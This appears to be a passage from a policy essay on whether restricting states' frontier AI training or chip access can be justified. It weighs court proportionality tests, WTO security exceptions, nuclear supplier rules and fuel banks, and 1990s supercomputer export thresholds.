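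How long the restriction lasts matters as much as its type. A company that needs five years to reorganise around today's models would lose little from a cap during that time. But Scher and colleagues think their cap might have to last for decades, and most companies would eventually finish adopting the models that existed when it began. After that, gains would have to come from cheaper chips, better software around the models and whatever training the cap still allowed. The draft would also restrict research on some of those.

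## Whether narrower denial is easier to justify

Even if a training-only restriction burdened ordinary users very little, a government would still need a good reason to impose it. Judges use the proportionality test to weigh such reasons when a government limits someone's rights for a public purpose. Governments that withhold chips from other states don't have to pass this test, but it is still useful for separating the parts of their case that depend on the restriction being narrow from the parts that don't.

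### Four questions from the courts

Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, trace the test from Germany to most of the world's constitutional courts. In its full form it has four steps:

1. Legitimacy: may the government pursue this aim at all?
2. Suitability: does the measure help to achieve the aim?
3. Necessity: would a less restrictive measure achieve it?
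4. Balance: do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected?

The order of the steps matters because a measure that fails an earlier step is disproportionate, however little harm it does. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) sets out the British version of the test, by the judge Lord Reed. It adds that a less restrictive alternative counts only if it would not unacceptably compromise the aim, and that the aim's importance counts only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement".

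Narrowing a restriction helps most in showing that it is necessary. A government that bans all AI chips to stop frontier training has to explain why it couldn't just limit training. Limiting only training avoids that objection, though critics can still propose something milder, such as inspections. Lord Reed warned judges not to take such arguments too far, since anyone with a little imagination can think of a slightly milder rule.

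Narrowing denial also improves the balance between its benefit and its harm, but less than it seems to, because reducing the harm can reduce the benefit too. Open-weight models, for example, reduce the harm of denial to an excluded state but also make the denial less effective. If supporters count such models when they estimate the harm, they should also count them when they estimate the benefit.

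Suitability is usually the easiest step to pass. British judges ask only for a logical connection between a measure and its aim, and they have accepted public health bans on fairly weak evidence. Supporters of denial could reasonably ask for similar leeway, since waiting for proof of a catastrophe would mean acting too late to prevent it.

### What a small cost leaves unsettled

A restriction that does little economic harm can still have an illegitimate aim. In December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the American chip controls. Its main charge, according to Jaffe (2026) in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, is that the United States restricts civilian goods to weaken other countries' technological development and preserve its own lead. American officials cite military and human rights concerns. China replies that chips mainly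 serve civilian purposes, according to *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*.

If the motive is to hold back a competitor, as China says, a narrower rule would only be a more efficient way to do it. But a rule's narrowness can be evidence of its motive. A government that wanted to slow a rival's whole economy would have little reason to spare the rival's banks and hospitals, so a rule that really spared them would make the security explanation more believable.

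Unequal treatment is a separate problem, and a British case shows that narrower restrictions can make it worse. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered the UK financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, in order to hinder Iran's nuclear weapons programme. The bank put its lost revenue at about $25 million a year. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), five of the nine UK Supreme Court judges held that the order was disproportionate because comparable banks posed the same risk and singling out one of them was arbitrary. The four dissenters thought the Treasury deserved wide latitude and had good reasons for leaving the other banks alone.

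The same objection applies to selective denial. A government that fears frontier training in another country has to explain why the same training is acceptable at home. It may have a good reason, for example that it can audit its own laboratories or that the other state has broken earlier agreements. Without such a reason, it is treating equal dangers differently, however narrow the denial is.

The excluded state has not consented either. The nearest thing to consent is its membership of the WTO, whose rules restrict export bans but let members protect their "essential security interests". A narrower ban would probably be little easier to justify under those rules. Jaffe explains that recent WTO dispute panels have asked only whether a measure is a plausible way to protect the interest, not whether it is the least restrictive way. They have been stricter about whether an "emergency in international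 relations" exists, and the United States lost on that point in 2022 in disputes over metal tariffs and over origin labels for goods from Hong Kong. Jaffe calls the legality of the chip controls a surprisingly close question.

*The National Security Exception at the WTO*, by Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, points out that the exception lets a member choose among many instruments, from tariffs to outright bans. The United States wants even more freedom and has proposed that members agree to let each judge its own security measures (*The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, 2026). *WTO 安全例外条款解释与适用研究* (鄂, 2024), a Chinese study of the exception, argues that the chip controls are too broad and severe to qualify, and urges all members to use the exception with restraint and define its key terms clearly.

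### When the broader rule is easier to defend

A broad cap can be easier to justify than a narrow denial if the states that write it also obey it. Suppose one group of states denies its rivals training runs above 10^26 operations, while another agrees to ban all runs above 10^24, including its own. The denial would be less disruptive, stopping none of the 13 national and scientific projects compared earlier, while the cap would stop five. But the states that adopt the cap show that they take the danger seriously by giving up something valuable themselves, and all of them have agreed to the same limit.

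These advantages are weaker for states outside the agreement, which have consented to neither a cap nor a denial and would lose access to chips under the MIRI draft. A cap also requires stronger evidence of danger than a denial does, because it burdens many more people. If the danger is exaggerated, sharing that burden fairly does not make the cap worthwhile.

A rule with a narrow purpose can also have broad effects. A national limit of 8,000 H200s, for example, might be meant only to prevent training runs of 10^26 operations, but it would leave more than four-fifths of ten million heavy users without service.

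Inspecting every AI chip sounds much more intrusive than limiting chips, but it could spare those users. The need for a chip limit therefore depends on whether inspections would work and whether the excluded state would accept them. If that state refused workable inspections, the suppliers would have a better case for limiting chips, and its government would share responsibility for the harm to those users.

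### Reactor fuel without enrichment plants

Nuclear suppliers have tried for decades to allow ordinary use of nuclear technology while restricting its most dangerous part. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises members the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear goods and information for peaceful purposes. But an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, as can a reprocessing plant, which recovers plutonium from used fuel.

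*New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs, 2011) describes how the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 46 countries, handled sales of uranium enrichment and reprocessing plants. Since 1978, its guidelines had urged restraint in selling either kind. After investigators confirmed in 2003 that smugglers had supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, President George W. Bush proposed denying both technologies to every country that didn't already have them. Nearly all the other members objected, and in 2011 the group settled on stricter conditions instead.

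*Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated for the group, requires a buyer to be an NPT member in full compliance, have no serious unresolved breach of its inspection agreement, control its own exports, and accept permanent safeguards. For enrichment plants, suppliers should seek a binding promise not to enrich uranium above 20%, and should try to deliver equipment that the buyer can run but not copy.

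States that meet the criteria are "eligible", and the special conditions must respect Article IV, but suppliers may also consider "any relevant factors" at their national discretion. Turkey had objected to vaguer criteria in an earlier draft, such as the stability of the buyer's region. The group removed them, but Hibbs thinks this changed nothing in substance because suppliers could still refuse on the same grounds. Suppliers had rarely sold the technology since 1978, and mostly to states that already had it. Meeting the published criteria therefore gave a state no assurance that anyone would sell to it.

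The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011) welcomed the guidelines for allowing transfers only to countries that meet their non-proliferation obligations. Many developing countries already thought that the group's restrictions contradicted Article IV, and Iran said it had built its own enrichment plants because of past denials. The Hindu (2011) reported that the new conditions would in effect cancel part of the exemption from nuclear trade restrictions that India had won in 2008. Hibbs disagrees, because that exemption had always left sensitive technology subject to the group's rules.

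Fuel banks were meant to reassure countries without enrichment plants. If a state lost its supply of low-enriched uranium and could not replace it commercially or from another government, it could buy some from a reserve at market prices, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Russia set aside 120 tonnes for one such reserve, which the IAEA's board approved in November 2009 by 23 votes to eight, with three abstentions. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves Russian fuel bank proposal* (2009) lists the opponents as Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela.

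A year later the board approved a second bank, to be run by the IAEA. AFP's *UN watchdog approves nuclear fuel bank* (2010) gives the vote as 28 to none, with six developing countries abstaining and Pakistan absent. Under the text, states' rights to produce their own fuel would "remain intact", according to Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*. But Deccan Herald's *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel* reports that some developing countries feared fuel banks could limit their right to develop full civilian programmes. Brazil and Argentina, which both abstained, had their own enrichment programmes to protect.

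Opposition may have weakened partly because countries trusted the IAEA more than Russia to supply fuel impartially. South Africa switched from voting against to abstaining. But a European diplomat told Arms Control Today for *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that some strong opponents had also left the board, so fewer governments changed their minds than the vote suggests.

The guarantee also had a practical gap. Reactors need finished fuel rods, and Trend reported that no country had promised to make them from the banks' uranium. An AI guarantee could have a similar gap if it promised chips without a good model to run on them, or a good model without chips.

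The comparison with nuclear fuel fails in two ways. Chips supplied for running models can also train them, whereas reactor fuel doesn't give its owner the means to enrich uranium. An AI equivalent of a fuel bank would therefore have to keep the chips abroad or under inspection. Moreover, the NPT's members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return Article IV recognized their right to peaceful nuclear energy. States that suppliers exclude from frontier training have made no such bargain, and nobody has promised them access to AI.

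### When ordinary computers caught up

In the 1990s, the American government also tried to restrict exports of the most powerful computers while leaving ordinary trade alone. It measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and divided countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, exports to countries such as China, India and Russia needed one above a threshold, and Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing.

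The threshold soon fell behind the market. In 1996, most computers up to 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) became free of licensing, according to a statement by the US Congress's auditors (GAO 2000). By August 2000 the threshold for countries such as Russia and China was 28,000 MTOPS, and in January 2002 the president raised it from 85,000 to 190,000. That was the seventh revision since 1993, and the seven revisions together had raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). One Nvidia H100 chip now performs very roughly 5,000 times as many operations a second as the 2002 limit allowed.

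These changes kept the controls fairly narrow, but GAO thought the government had justified the changes poorly. The law required the government to examine whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, what military uses the newly decontrolled computers might have, and how those uses would affect national security. The government addressed only the first question, and relied on what manufacturers told it. Its report named ten companies that would sell machines near the new limit by early 2002, but GAO found only one that did. The government had also been unable to check how buyers in China used many of the computers they already had.

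Buyers could get around the controls by linking several permitted machines, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective for this reason. The State Department said linking made effective control impossible, but a Defense Department analysis found that linked machines could not match a single supercomputer.

Linking is a bigger problem for AI, because developers already train large models on thousands of linked chips. The supercomputer controls also had a different aim, which was to preserve a military advantage. They lost much of their purpose once rivals could buy similar machines elsewhere, so raising the threshold made sense. But if frontier training is dangerous in itself, cheaper training is a reason to lower the limit, as the MIRI draft recognises. Ordinary users of AI therefore can't count on the limit being raised, as it was for computer buyers in the 1990s.

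### Conditions for a justified narrow denial

American export law requires officials to consider three things before controlling an emerging technology, according to Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025): its development abroad, the effect of controls on its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. This list omits the harms most relevant here, such as a foreign hospital losing its AI service. Cremean would allow only narrow, short-term controls, in fields where military uses outweigh civilian ones. General-purpose AI chips would probably not meet that standard. Sastry and colleagues are more favourable to controls on computing, but they recommend regular reviews and legal safeguards.

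A government that wants others to accept that its denial is narrow should first publish a threshold, state what counts towards it, and identify the particular danger it addresses. It should also explain how it derives a limit on chips from a limit on training. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a refusal protects against frontier training or just hurts a competitor. The 2011 nuclear guidelines show that published criteria are of little use if suppliers can refuse a qualified buyer for any reason.

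Ordinary users would also need assured access to enough computing, a usable model and the software to run it. Chips for heavy use would have to be under inspection or abroad, with a promise that service will continue during disputes. If the two sides can't agree on either arrangement, the denial is broad and its supporters have to defend it as such.

Reviews should happen at least once a year. The nuclear suppliers planned to review their enrichment rules every five years, but if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls 243-fold over five years. The British law behind the Bank Mellat order is a better model because any order under it expires after a year, as the UK Supreme Court noted, so the government has to make its case again. A review of an AI denial should measure how much ordinary use the denial has prevented and check whether it still delays anything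 dangerous. To avoid the mistake of 2002, reviewers should not rely on the companies that want to sell the chips.

People who lose access need notice, reasons and an appeal to someone other than the official who refused them. In the Bank Mellat case, six of the nine judges held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before issuing the order. Chip buyers have weaker protection. Cremean finds that American courts usually defer to export officials. China's WTO complaint had not reached a panel when Jaffe's article appeared, more than three years after it was filed.

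Governments are unlikely to let outsiders overrule their judgement of which states are dangerous. In its proposal at the WTO, the United States calls litigation over essential security "futile". Governments might more readily accept a panel that decides only whether a particular use is ordinary and whether the applicant's computing is either too small for a forbidden training run or monitored well enough to rule one out. Such a panel could answer a hospital's application within weeks.
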